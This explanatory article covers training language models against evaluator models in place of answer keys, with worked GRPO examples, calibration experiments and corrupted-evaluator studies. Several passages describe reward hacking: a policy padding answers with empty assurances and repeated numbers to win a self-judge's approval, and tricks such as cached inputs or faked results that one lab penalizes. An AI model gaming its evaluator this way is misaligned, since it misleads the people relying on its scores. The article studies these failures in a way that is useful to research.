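# Training language models with an evaluator model instead of reference answers in domains with little labelled data

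## How a model can grade answers that have no answer key

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and later training teaches it to answer questions well. Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, the answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. The simplest way to score the policy's answer is to compare it with a known correct one. When nobody has written down the correct answer and no expert is free to read thousands of attempts, developers can use a second model, called an evaluator, to do the scoring.

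### What a reference answer does

A reference answer is an answer that a person wrote or checked, and a set of them is an answer key. In supervised training, the model learns to copy the reference. The algorithm raises the probability of each word of the reference, given the words before it, and the model produces no answer of its own. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, and the reference is used only to check it. The key to a mathematics problem can therefore be a single number, and the model finds by trial which chains of reasoning lead to it. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of it in *Checking the Checkers* and report that most open reasoning models now depend on it.

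Grading against a reference answer requires tasks that end in something short and checkable. A treatment plan or a translation has many good versions, so comparing an answer with only one of them is a poor test of its quality. Even short answers are hard to match outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that simple matching rules recognise 86 to 93% of correct mathematical answers on average, but only 35 to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, where the same fact can be worded in many ways.

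When there is no answer key, somebody has to write one. In medicine or finance, this means paying for a specialist's expensive time. In a language with few speakers online, there may be little text to start from and few people to hire. Such fields and languages are called low-resource domains. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) add in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* that the truth is uncertain in many realistic settings, so money alone would not produce a key.

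Answer keys also contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human verdicts on the steps of mathematical solutions. An evaluator therefore does not need to be perfect to match an answer key, which is also expensive to produce.

### Kinds of evaluator

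The reward model, the oldest kind of evaluator, is a language model that outputs one number per answer. Developers usually train it on preference pairs, in which an annotator has marked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training fits the scores r so that the probability of answer A beating answer B equals σ(r_A − r_B), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, a score of 3 on one prompt need not mean the same thing as a score of 3 on another.

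A judge is a general language model prompted to evaluate answers. It needs no additional training, which is much of its appeal where data are scarce. In the usual formats, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge either rates one answer on a scale or compares two answers and picks one. The score can also come from the judge's probabilities instead of its written verdict. Rentschler and Roberts asked their evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward.

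A single overall score doesn't show what the judge looked at. A rubric splits the score into weighted criteria for one prompt, and the judge marks each as met or not met. The rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for advice to call an ambulance and two for asking about current medicines. *RAR^2* (2026) defines the reward as the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total positive weight.

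The most important factor for low-resource domains is whether the evaluator sees a reference answer. An evaluator with a reference mostly has to read and compare, while one without a reference must decide from its own knowledge whether the answer is right. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends supplying a reference for factual tasks on which the evaluator may lack reliable knowledge. This advice is hard to follow in a specialist field or a small language, because the areas without reference answers tend to be the ones the evaluator knows least about.

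A judge model's grades can vary even when it has a reference answer. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a test in which a strong judge graded the same 100 replies from a Tamil language model four times. The judge was given the prompt and reference answer with each reply, and ran at a setting meant to make its output repeatable, but it rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 of the replies usable.

### One training step with numbers

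Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. The model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a score from the evaluator or the answer key. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get that answer's advantage. Training then makes the words of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

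Suppose the policy writes four answers to one question and only the first is correct. Grading against the answer key gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. A judge that has not seen the key gives 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.40.

| Answer | Correct? | Reward from key | Advantage from key | Reward from judge | Advantage from judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | +0.75 | 0.7 | +0.30 |
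| B | no | 0 | −0.25 | 0.6 | +0.20 |
| C | no | 0 | −0.25 | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| D | no | 0 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −0.30 |

The judge ranked the right answer first and did well by most standards, but it still reinforced answer B, which is wrong. B received two fifths of the total reinforcement in this step.

The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This makes the problem slightly worse here, because the judge's scores vary less than the key's. After division, the correct answer's advantage is 1.73 under the key and 1.18 under the judge, while B's advantage under the judge rises from 0.20 to 0.78. Rentschler and Roberts leave the division out. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), an experiment from the company FuturixAI that trains a small model on mathematics with and without the key, also omits it.

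The subtraction cancels any error that raises or lowers every score in a group by the same amount. If the judge had been more generous and given scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, every advantage would have been the same. The advantages depend on how the evaluator orders and spaces the answers within a group. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the ordering in groups of eight answers with exactly one correct. Their own evaluator ranked the correct answer highest 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model and 12.5% for chance. Even the better evaluator therefore gave its largest reward to a wrong answer in about two groups out of five.

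When every answer in a group is wrong, an answer key scores them all zero, so all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A judge's scores will nearly always differ a little, so GRPO pushes the policy towards the wrong answer the judge scored highest. This gives useful partial credit if that answer was nearly right, but if it was only well phrased, the policy learns to phrase wrong answers well.

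### Ways for a score to be wrong

When an evaluator answers only yes or no, a wrong answer that it accepts is a false positive. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approved a response that was just a colon. A correct answer that it rejects is a false negative, as when a checker compares character strings and rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Subtracting both error rates from one gives J, which measures how much of the true signal the evaluator passes on.

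When the evaluator gives a probability, it should also be calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches the observed frequency. Of all answers scored at 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor found one poorly calibrated reward model whose raw scores amounted to a probability of 0.90 where 47% of answers were correct. Calibration would not have prevented the accident in the table above, because a perfectly calibrated judge can give 0.6 to ten answers of which six are correct, and the four wrong ones still receive 0.6.

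The proxy reward is the score that training uses, which can differ from the quality it stands for. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the proxy is the evaluator's probability of "Yes", and it stands for whether the solution is correct. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without raising true quality, or while lowering it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a medical example in which training against a rubric lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate measure of whether its answers were appropriate.

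Overoptimization is the stage of training when the proxy score keeps rising but true quality falls. It often follows a long period of real improvement, so a developer who watches only the proxy score won't notice the change. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one policy's rating on the scale used to represent true quality rose to 803, then fell to 501 as training continued.

### Why the substitution might work, and what would break it

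The case for replacing an answer key with an evaluator holds only if judging an answer is easier than producing one, the evaluator knows the field well enough to judge, and its errors do not grow as the policy trains against it.

Judging an answer seems easier than producing one, just as checking a finished sudoku takes much less time than solving it. There is also some experimental evidence for this. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on grade-school arithmetic problems, using the model as its own evaluator without access to the answers. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and stayed close to that of an otherwise identical run that used the answer key. If judging took the same skill as answering, a model that got about 70% of the problems wrong should have been a very poor evaluator. Swapping the evaluator also changed the outcome less than swapping the policy did, and they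 interpret this as further evidence that checking is easier.

Part of the rise from 30% may have had little to do with judging, because the policy was a Qwen model. Agnihotri and Kapoor point to earlier work in which Qwen models improved even when trained on random rewards.

Judging an answer is no easier than producing one when the only way to check it is to do the work again. This is true of a diagnosis or a ten-year forecast, but not of a sudoku, where the completed grid shows whether it is correct. The advantage of judging also seems to shrink as problems get harder. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free evaluator that wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter, where a policy has most to learn.

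An evaluator needs knowledge of the field as well as skill at checking, because it can follow every step of an argument without knowing that the dose in the last line is dangerous. Agnihotri and Kapoor examined the answers their evaluator scored above 0.9. In mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, 87 to 94% of those answers were right, compared with 76% in graduate-level science (on only 49 answers) and 74% in programming (on 487). They attribute the lower figures to limits on what the evaluator could know. The science exceeded what a model of that size had learned, they argue, and a model that reads code without running it cannot detect the rare input on which the code fails.

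Adding more judges helps less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models judging together provided about as much information as two independent votes. Models trained on similar text have similar gaps. The claim is most likely to fail where the published literature is thin or out of date, or where the language barely appears in training data. It is also more likely to fail when the policy and the evaluator are the same model, because a model that makes an error when answering will probably miss it when judging.

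An evaluator's error rate may not stay constant during training, for two reasons. First, the policy changes. A developer may test the evaluator on today's answers, but next week's policy will write different and often better-looking ones. Gupta and Joshi report a reference-free evaluator that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Second, training reinforces whatever scores well, so wrong answers that the evaluator scores highly become more common. An error that affected one answer in a thousand at the start can end up in most answers.

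Rentschler and Roberts saw this happen when they continued their self-judging run far past the point where accuracy levelled off. Reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The policy filled its solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct and repeated the final number over and over, and the evaluator still gave them high scores. A panel of four evaluators produced a smoother reward curve but the same collapse. A very small answer key did help. When the evaluator's prompt included the true answer 1% of the time, accuracy slipped only slightly, and at 10% it held steady. This may be the paper's most useful result for anyone who can get only a few expert labels, although it comes from arithmetic, where the true answer is a single, indisputable number.

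Other runs have gone better. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign of reward hacking over 100 training steps. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trained software agents on their own verdicts, the policy's agreement with an outside judge weakened somewhat late in training, but the agents kept improving. An evaluator probably works for only a limited number of steps, and that number isn't known in advance.

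Testing the evaluator beforehand gives limited protection. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test did not always produce the best policy. The policy that fell from 803 to 501 had learned from a judge with special training for the job, and it finished behind a policy that had learned from the same judge without that training, which ended at 542. But when the judges answered without reasoning first, the policy that learned from the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout.

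### From human preferences to the laboratories of 2026

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of behaviours by an artificial agent, trained a reward model on their choices, and used that model to train the agent. Developers of language models later did the same with pairs of written answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Collecting comparisons from people was expensive, and language models were getting better at making them.

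Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, credit the first use of AI feedback in place of human feedback to Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. In their 2022 paper, *Constitutional AI*, a language model used a short written list of principles to decide which of two answers was less harmful. People still compared answers for helpfulness, and one reward model learned from both sets of labels. The general method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Harrison Lee and colleagues then removed the reward model and had an off-the-shelf language model score answers directly during training. Zhong and colleagues explain that this eases a familiar problem with reward models, which learn from one set of answers and then have to score different ones as training changes the model that writes them.

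For a while, the most visible progress came from exact checks instead. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks when it trained its R1 model. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that it gave reward hacking and cost as its reasons. But exact checks cover only some of what people ask a model to do. By April 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, which introduced DeepSeek's own generative evaluator, described getting accurate rewards outside checkable questions as a key challenge for reinforcement learning.

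According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses simple rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has dropped reward models that output only a number. Instead, it writes rubrics for the training prompts, and the policy, the model being trained, uses them to reason to a verdict. Reinforcement learning with GRPO improves both the policy's answers and its judging.

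DeepSeek says this design gives highly robust scores from a minimal set of human annotations, but offers no measurement to support this. An evaluator that improves with the policy has a better chance of keeping up with it, but the design also gives both the same blind spots.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, took a similar approach. *Kimi K2* (2025) combined checkable rewards with a "self-critique" reward, in which the model compared pairs of its own answers against a rubric. Its successor, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters introduced in *Kimi K3* (2026), has a more elaborate judge, which Agnihotri and Kapoor describe as an agent that writes a rubric for the task and then ranks the candidate answers in a tournament of two-way comparisons.

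Moonshot's engineers also guard against cheating by the policy, according to the commentary *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. In tasks that require fast graphics-chip code, they penalize known tricks, such as storing inputs to avoid recomputing them. A web project with a faked result scores zero. The judge inspects a disposable copy of the policy's workspace, so scoring doesn't change the original.

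DeepSeek still creates answer keys where it can. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it put most of its effort into automated pipelines that invent checkable tasks together with their reference solutions, and it credits better data and training environments for essentially all of the model's gains. Judges grade the remaining tasks, but the reliability of their scores is mostly undocumented. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who are promoting their own calibrated evaluator, note that neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has reported whether its judge's scores are calibrated. The *Kimi K2* report lists finer handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work.

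## Mathematics: training with the answer key hidden

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to measure how well an evaluator can replace reference answers. An answer key exists, so researchers can hide it from one training run, give it to another and compare the resulting policies. They can also use the hidden key to check every score the evaluator gives during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor did both in November 2026.

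### Four runs that differ only in the reward

Their policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on 5,584 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. At each of 100 steps, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. The four runs differed only in the source of the reward.

In the first run, a program compared each final answer with the key. In the second, the reward came from the evaluator that Agnihotri and Kapoor had built from a 27-billion-parameter model. The third used an ordinary judge based on the same model, and the fourth gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random.

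They then tested each policy against reference answers on MATH500, 500 separate problems from the same collection, and on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, a harder American competition with 30 problems a year. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reward used in training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Random | 72.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 |
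| Ordinary judge | 75.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Calibrated evaluator | 76.8 | 16.5 | 10.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 14.4 | 13.1 |

Training with the calibrated evaluator raised the MATH500 score by 4.65 points, and training with the answer key raised it by 4.75. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.75 points in favour of the key to 1.50 in favour of the evaluator, so the key could still be slightly better. The AIME results are inconclusive because the evaluator did better on one test and the key on the other, and 30 problems are too few to show which is better.

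Training with the ordinary judge also worked well, achieving about 70% of the gain from training with the answer key. It scored 1.3 points lower than training with the calibrated evaluator, but that difference is within the noise. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested one saved policy twice and got scores of 74.85 and 73.90.

Other measurements suggest that training with the evaluator and training with the key had similar effects on the policy. With the evaluator, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7% on the hardest level, but by only 2.6 points on the three easiest levels. The run with the key showed the same pattern. The policy also reasoned at greater length after both runs. The average MATH500 answer grew from 837 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,056 with the evaluator and 1,049 with the key, but only to 856 with the ordinary judge. Longer answers can be a sign of reward hacking, but the run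 with the key, where the reward was exact, produced nearly the same growth.

### From a question to a reward

The calibrated evaluator reads the problem, the policy's answer and a fixed question: "Is the assistant's final answer to this math problem correct?" The question has two options, one for a correct final answer and one for an answer that is wrong, missing or not stated. Agnihotri and Kapoor call this a typed question because its possible answers are fixed in advance. The evaluator writes no text. An added output layer, which they trained on general decision-making, turns the model's internal state into a probability for each option.

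Language models tend to favour an option because of its place in the list. To cancel this bias, the evaluator answers the question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and averages the two probabilities of "correct". Averaging matters much more for the ordinary judge, whose probabilities come from how likely it is to write each option's letter next. Without averaging, the judge lost 5.4 points of accuracy on one set of test answers and 8.8 on another, while the calibrated evaluator never lost more than 0.8.

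The last step is Platt scaling, which corrects a model's probabilities with two fitted numbers, a and b. It converts the averaged probability p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It then multiplies by a, adds b and converts the result back into a probability:

r = σ(a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

For the calibrated evaluator, the fit gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. If the averaged probability is 0.80, the odds are 4 to 1, and their logarithm is 1.386. Multiplying by 1.036 and subtracting 0.556 gives 0.880, which converts back to a probability of about 0.71, and this is used as the reward. The correction lowers the score because the evaluator's scores were too high on the answers used for the fit.

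The ordinary judge needed a stronger correction (a = 0.718, b = −0.799), which turns a raw score of 0.80 into 0.55 and 0.20 into 0.14. This shrinks the gap between the two scores from 0.60 to 0.41, whereas the calibrated evaluator's correction leaves a gap of 0.59.

Platt scaling never changes the order of the answers, because a higher raw probability always gives a higher corrected one. It can therefore affect only the spacing of the scores within a GRPO group.

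Fitting a and b requires labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 1,024 answers to MATH problems, written by four other models and each marked right or wrong, and then kept a and b fixed during training. The evaluator never saw the key to the training problems, but its developers used known answers to prepare it. They say calibration takes "about a hundred labels". Their tests on fixed sets of answers support this, but the training run that matched the key used 1,024.

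### Checking the probabilities during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor logged whether each of the 25,600 answers in each run was correct, which let them measure the evaluator's calibration as the policy changed. For their first measure, expected calibration error (ECE), they sorted the answers into ten bins by the evaluator's stated probability, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. They then compared each bin's average stated probability with its share of correct answers. If the average is 0.75 and 65% of the answers are correct, the difference is 0.10. The ECE is the average of the absolute differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

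An evaluator can have a perfect ECE without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For example, if 70% of answers are correct and the evaluator gives every answer a probability of 0.70, its ECE is zero. The Brier score penalizes this failure. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and this evaluator would score 0.21.

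During training, the calibrated evaluator had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the ordinary judge. Both scored answers too low on average, but the calibrated evaluator's average score stayed within 0.04 to 0.06 of the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. This is good evidence against reward hacking over that period, because a policy that had learned to fool the evaluator would have pushed the average reward above its true accuracy.

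It is less clear that calibration improved the policy. The ordinary judge received the same question, the same averaging over option orders and its own Platt fit on the same labels, so comparing the two evaluators tests the specially trained output layer. No run used the new evaluator without its Platt fit, so the results don't show how much calibration contributed to the 4.65 points.

### Why one run used random rewards

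Reinforcement learning can raise a model's test score even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an older mathematics model from the same family. Rewards from an answer key raised its MATH500 accuracy by 29.1 points, rewards for matching a wrong label by 24.1, and random rewards by 21.4. Without a random-reward run for comparison, a researcher testing a worthless evaluator on this model could have credited the evaluator with a 20-point gain.

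With random rewards, a good answer is as likely as a bad one to score above its group's average, so training should achieve nothing. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops rewarding a change once a word's probability has moved too far from its earlier value. At their setting of 20%, the upper limit for a word with a probability of 0.85 is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never applies. A word with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. The model's common habits can therefore grow more freely than its rare ones.

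Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were much more accurate than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Llama and OLMo models had no similarly helpful habit and mostly didn't improve. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the average gain from random rewards disappeared, although a few runs still improved sharply.

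The model's starting score was also misleadingly low. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python added 15.0 points without any training. A prompt of meaningless placeholder Latin added 19.4 points.

Other researchers dispute the clipping explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results to test problems that had leaked into the model's training text. According to Gupta and Joshi, its main evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards lead the model to recall stored answers instead of reasoning.

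But leaked problems can't be the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found similar gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another reasoning model, and calculated that the effect of clipping is too small for a model to learn anything useful from it. They argue that random rewards reinforce few mistakes in a strong model because it makes few to begin with.

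*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) then found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. It compared two saved versions of one OLMo model, from just before and just after the start of a training phase with more task-focused text. In 16 pairs of runs, both versions learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. When trained on answers written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the model that was learning, though the exact mechanism remains unsettled.

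Random rewards raised MATH500 accuracy by 0.65 points in Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, which is indistinguishable from zero. The policy trained on random rewards solved 25 problems that the untrained policy had failed in all four attempts, but it lost 22 others. The policy trained with the calibrated evaluator gained 31 and lost 15.

This makes it likely that the evaluator's judgements caused the improvement, but a single run with random rewards is a weak control. Mao and colleagues found that results varied widely between runs. One run of the later OLMo version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, although the average gain was only 4.5 points. Shao and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model began to benefit from random rewards only after 100 steps, which is when Agnihotri and Kapoor stopped.

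The same doubt applies to much of the field, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend including runs with random rewards, using more than one model family, and testing on problems written after the model's training text was collected. Using newer problems makes a large difference. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models Shao and colleagues studied, the rewards that didn't use the answer key changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

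### Why a better evaluator gave only a slightly better policy

The calibrated evaluator had half the ordinary judge's calibration error and was better at picking out the correct answer in a group. But the policy trained with it finished only 1.3 points ahead, which may be noise. The lead was small partly because the policy's eight answers were all right or all wrong in 57% of groups. Better ranking cannot favour right answers over wrong ones in those groups, so the better evaluator had an advantage in only the other 43%.

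The spacing of the scores matters as well as their order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish an evaluator's accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, from its reward variance, which measures how widely its scores differ across the answers the policy is likely to write. They proved that training is slow when the variance is low, however accurate the evaluator is. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

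Experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, confirmed the effect. A strong reward model supplied the "true reward", a stand-in for true quality. One evaluator ranked every pair of answers as the true reward did, but its scores were close together, with a variance of 0.111. Another ranked only 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly, but its scores had a variance of 0.630. Training on the perfectly accurate evaluator raised true reward scores more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. For roughly the first two passes through the prompts, training on a learned evaluator beat training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.256.

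Training was faster with the learned evaluators, but in longer runs true quality levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. Across the evaluators in the experiment, the average of accuracy and variance predicted early improvement better than either measure alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

The best evaluator also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that an evaluator can give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers but nearly equal scores to another's. When they trained several Pythia and Llama models with publicly available reward models, different reward models worked best for different policies.

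The Platt fit pushed the ordinary judge's scores closer together and left the calibrated evaluator's spacing almost unchanged. The version of GRPO used here doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so closer scores produce smaller updates. This may explain some of the difference between the two mathematics evaluators.

Calibration and variance can also work against each other. A calibrated evaluator that knows little about a field should give nearly every answer a score close to the average success rate. Because those scores vary little, the policy learns slowly. It would learn faster from an overconfident evaluator, but some of what it learned would be wrong. In a low-resource domain, calibration can limit how much the policy learns from the evaluator's mistakes, but it can't supply the knowledge the evaluator lacks.

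### Where the evaluator fell behind the key

If the policy already gets most problems right or fails them completely, an obvious next step is to train on hard problems and give partial credit. Agnihotri and Kapoor selected the 1,758 training problems on which the untrained policy got at most three of eight answers right. It got none right on 823 of them, so an answer key would have given it nothing to learn from on those problems.

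For these problems, they added a second typed question that asks which step of the solution contains the first error. The evaluator gives a probability to each step and to the possibility that there is no error. From these probabilities, they calculate progress, the expected share of the solution that comes before the first mistake. The reward is then

r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress

where r is the calibrated probability that the final answer is correct. If r is 0.2 and the first mistake probably comes halfway through, the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4.

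The evaluator found real mistakes. For 800 failed answers, Agnihotri and Kapoor had the policy finish the solution again, starting either just before or just after the step the evaluator had marked as the first error. The policy succeeded 13.3% of the time when it started before that step and 6.9% when it started after. With a randomly chosen step, the two rates were almost equal.

After 50 steps of training on the hard problems, the policy trained with the evaluator scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for the policy trained with the answer key. The difference is within the noise, but the policy trained with the key was also more accurate on the training problems, at 23.0% to 19.6%, and Agnihotri and Kapoor treat the evaluator's shortfall as real. Using the key to identify correct answers and the evaluator to give partial credit to wrong ones produced the best result, 75.7%, though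 this was not significantly better than using the key alone.

Training with the evaluator was also slower. Each step took about 13.5 minutes when the evaluator answered both questions about every answer, compared with about 4 minutes using only the answer key.

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the shortfall to overconfidence. On hard problems, the evaluator's average stated probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. On the full training set, the same evaluator had been slightly too cautious. A fixed correction would be expected to produce this reversal. The Platt correction was fitted to a collection in which only 36% of the MATH answers were correct, so its scores are too low when the policy usually succeeds and too high when it usually fails.

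Overconfidence alone is a doubtful explanation, though, because GRPO cancels any error that raises every score in a group equally. The small gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers was a more serious problem. Correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the answer key gives 1 and 0. Some of the 0.41 was deliberate partial credit. The evaluator also failed to recognize many correct answers. With a pass mark of 0.5, it accepted 65% of them and 9 to 10% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.55.

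Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the correction on about a hundred labelled hard answers, but they haven't tested this in training. Refitting could change the spacing of the scores but not their order, so a correct answer that scored below a wrong one would stay below it.

### What carries over to other fields

The main result comes from one run per reward, with one small policy and one subject. The researchers work for the company that built the evaluator, but they have made the evaluator public and say they will release every answer and score.

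The evaluator's size may matter most for low-resource domains. The evaluator has about 15 times as many parameters as the policy and can probably solve many of the training problems without the key. It may even have memorized some of the answers, because MATH is an old public collection and the evaluator is built on a Qwen model. Comparing the evaluator with the ordinary judge controls for the underlying model's knowledge, but comparing either with the key does not. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about specialist fields in which the evaluator has little more knowledge than the policy.

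Agnihotri and Kapoor tested calibration in five other areas by scoring a fixed set of 1,024 answers from each. The table shows the ECE before correction, after the Platt fit from mathematics, and, for the two weakest areas, after a new fit on 100 labelled answers from the same area.

| Area | Calibrated evaluator, uncorrected | With mathematics fit | With 100 local labels | Ordinary judge, uncorrected | With mathematics fit |
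|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.084 | 0.048 | – | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | – | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | – | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Programming | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The correction learned from mathematics helped the calibrated evaluator in all four other areas but made the ordinary judge worse in all of them. A developer who has labels in one field and applies the correction in another could therefore make an evaluator worse without noticing. Even for the calibrated evaluator, the correction removed only about an eighth of the error in programming.

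The local labels helped more. A hundred right-or-wrong verdicts, which a hospital or a small research group could realistically collect, reduced the programming error from 0.142 to 0.090. The labels made less difference in graduate-level science, where the error fell from 0.088 to 0.075. No one has yet trained a policy on the recalibrated scores in either area.

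## Deliberately corrupted evaluators: which errors damage training

The evaluators in the mathematics experiment made several kinds of error at once, so it is hard to tell how much each kind damaged training. Other researchers have isolated each kind by corrupting an exact checker in one known way and training a policy on the corrupted rewards. They then measure the policy's true accuracy with the uncorrupted checker.

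### How errors shrink the signal

Suppose an evaluator answers only yes or no, and its chance of error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer then earns, on average, the false positive rate. A correct answer earns one minus the false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi combine the two cases in one equation:

average reward = false positive rate + J × true reward

An answer's average reward from the evaluator is the false positive rate plus J × its true reward, where the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and J is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the false positive rate and leaves J × (true reward − the group's average true reward). This is J times the advantage an answer key would have given.

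Training can still push the policy towards correct answers when most of the answers the evaluator accepts are wrong. Suppose the policy gets 5% of its answers right in a hard field, and the evaluator has 20% false positives and 5% false negatives. Of 2,000 answers, 100 are correct and 1,900 are wrong. The evaluator accepts 95 of the correct ones and 380 of the wrong ones, so only one accepted answer in five is correct, but J is 1 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.75. A correct answer receives an average reward of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.20. After GRPO subtracts the overall average of 0.2375, correct answers have an average advantage of +0.71 and wrong ones −0.04, compared with +0.95 and −0.05 with an answer key.

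Single steps are much noisier than these averages. All eight answers in a group are wrong 66% of the time. With an answer key, the policy learns nothing from such a group, but this evaluator accepts at least one wrong answer in 83% of these groups, and GRPO reinforces it. The policy can still learn because random errors reward a different wrong answer each time, so their effects cancel out over many steps.

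### Random errors: learning, drift or collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used J to predict the course of a whole training run. They treat each question as a choice between correct and wrong answers, with p as the policy's probability of giving a wrong one. In the original form of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, p changes at a rate proportional to

−(J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

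where σ is the standard deviation of the evaluator's rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers become rarer. At zero, accuracy drifts without improving, and below zero the policy learns to answer wrongly.

The formula also implies that training is slow in hard fields. With a perfect evaluator, the policy improves about twelve times more slowly on a question it gets right 5% of the time than on one it gets right half the time. On the harder question, the evaluator in the example above would reduce the speed to 38% of that with a perfect evaluator, rather than 75%, because its false positives also raise σ.

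Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for 1,410 steps on the verdicts of a test suite, reversing some verdicts at random, and repeated each setting five times.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
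| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The untrained policy solved 12.8% of the problems. Training with an evaluator that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved on this. In the last two rows, training stagnated at 50% false positives, and at 60% the trained policy solved almost nothing.

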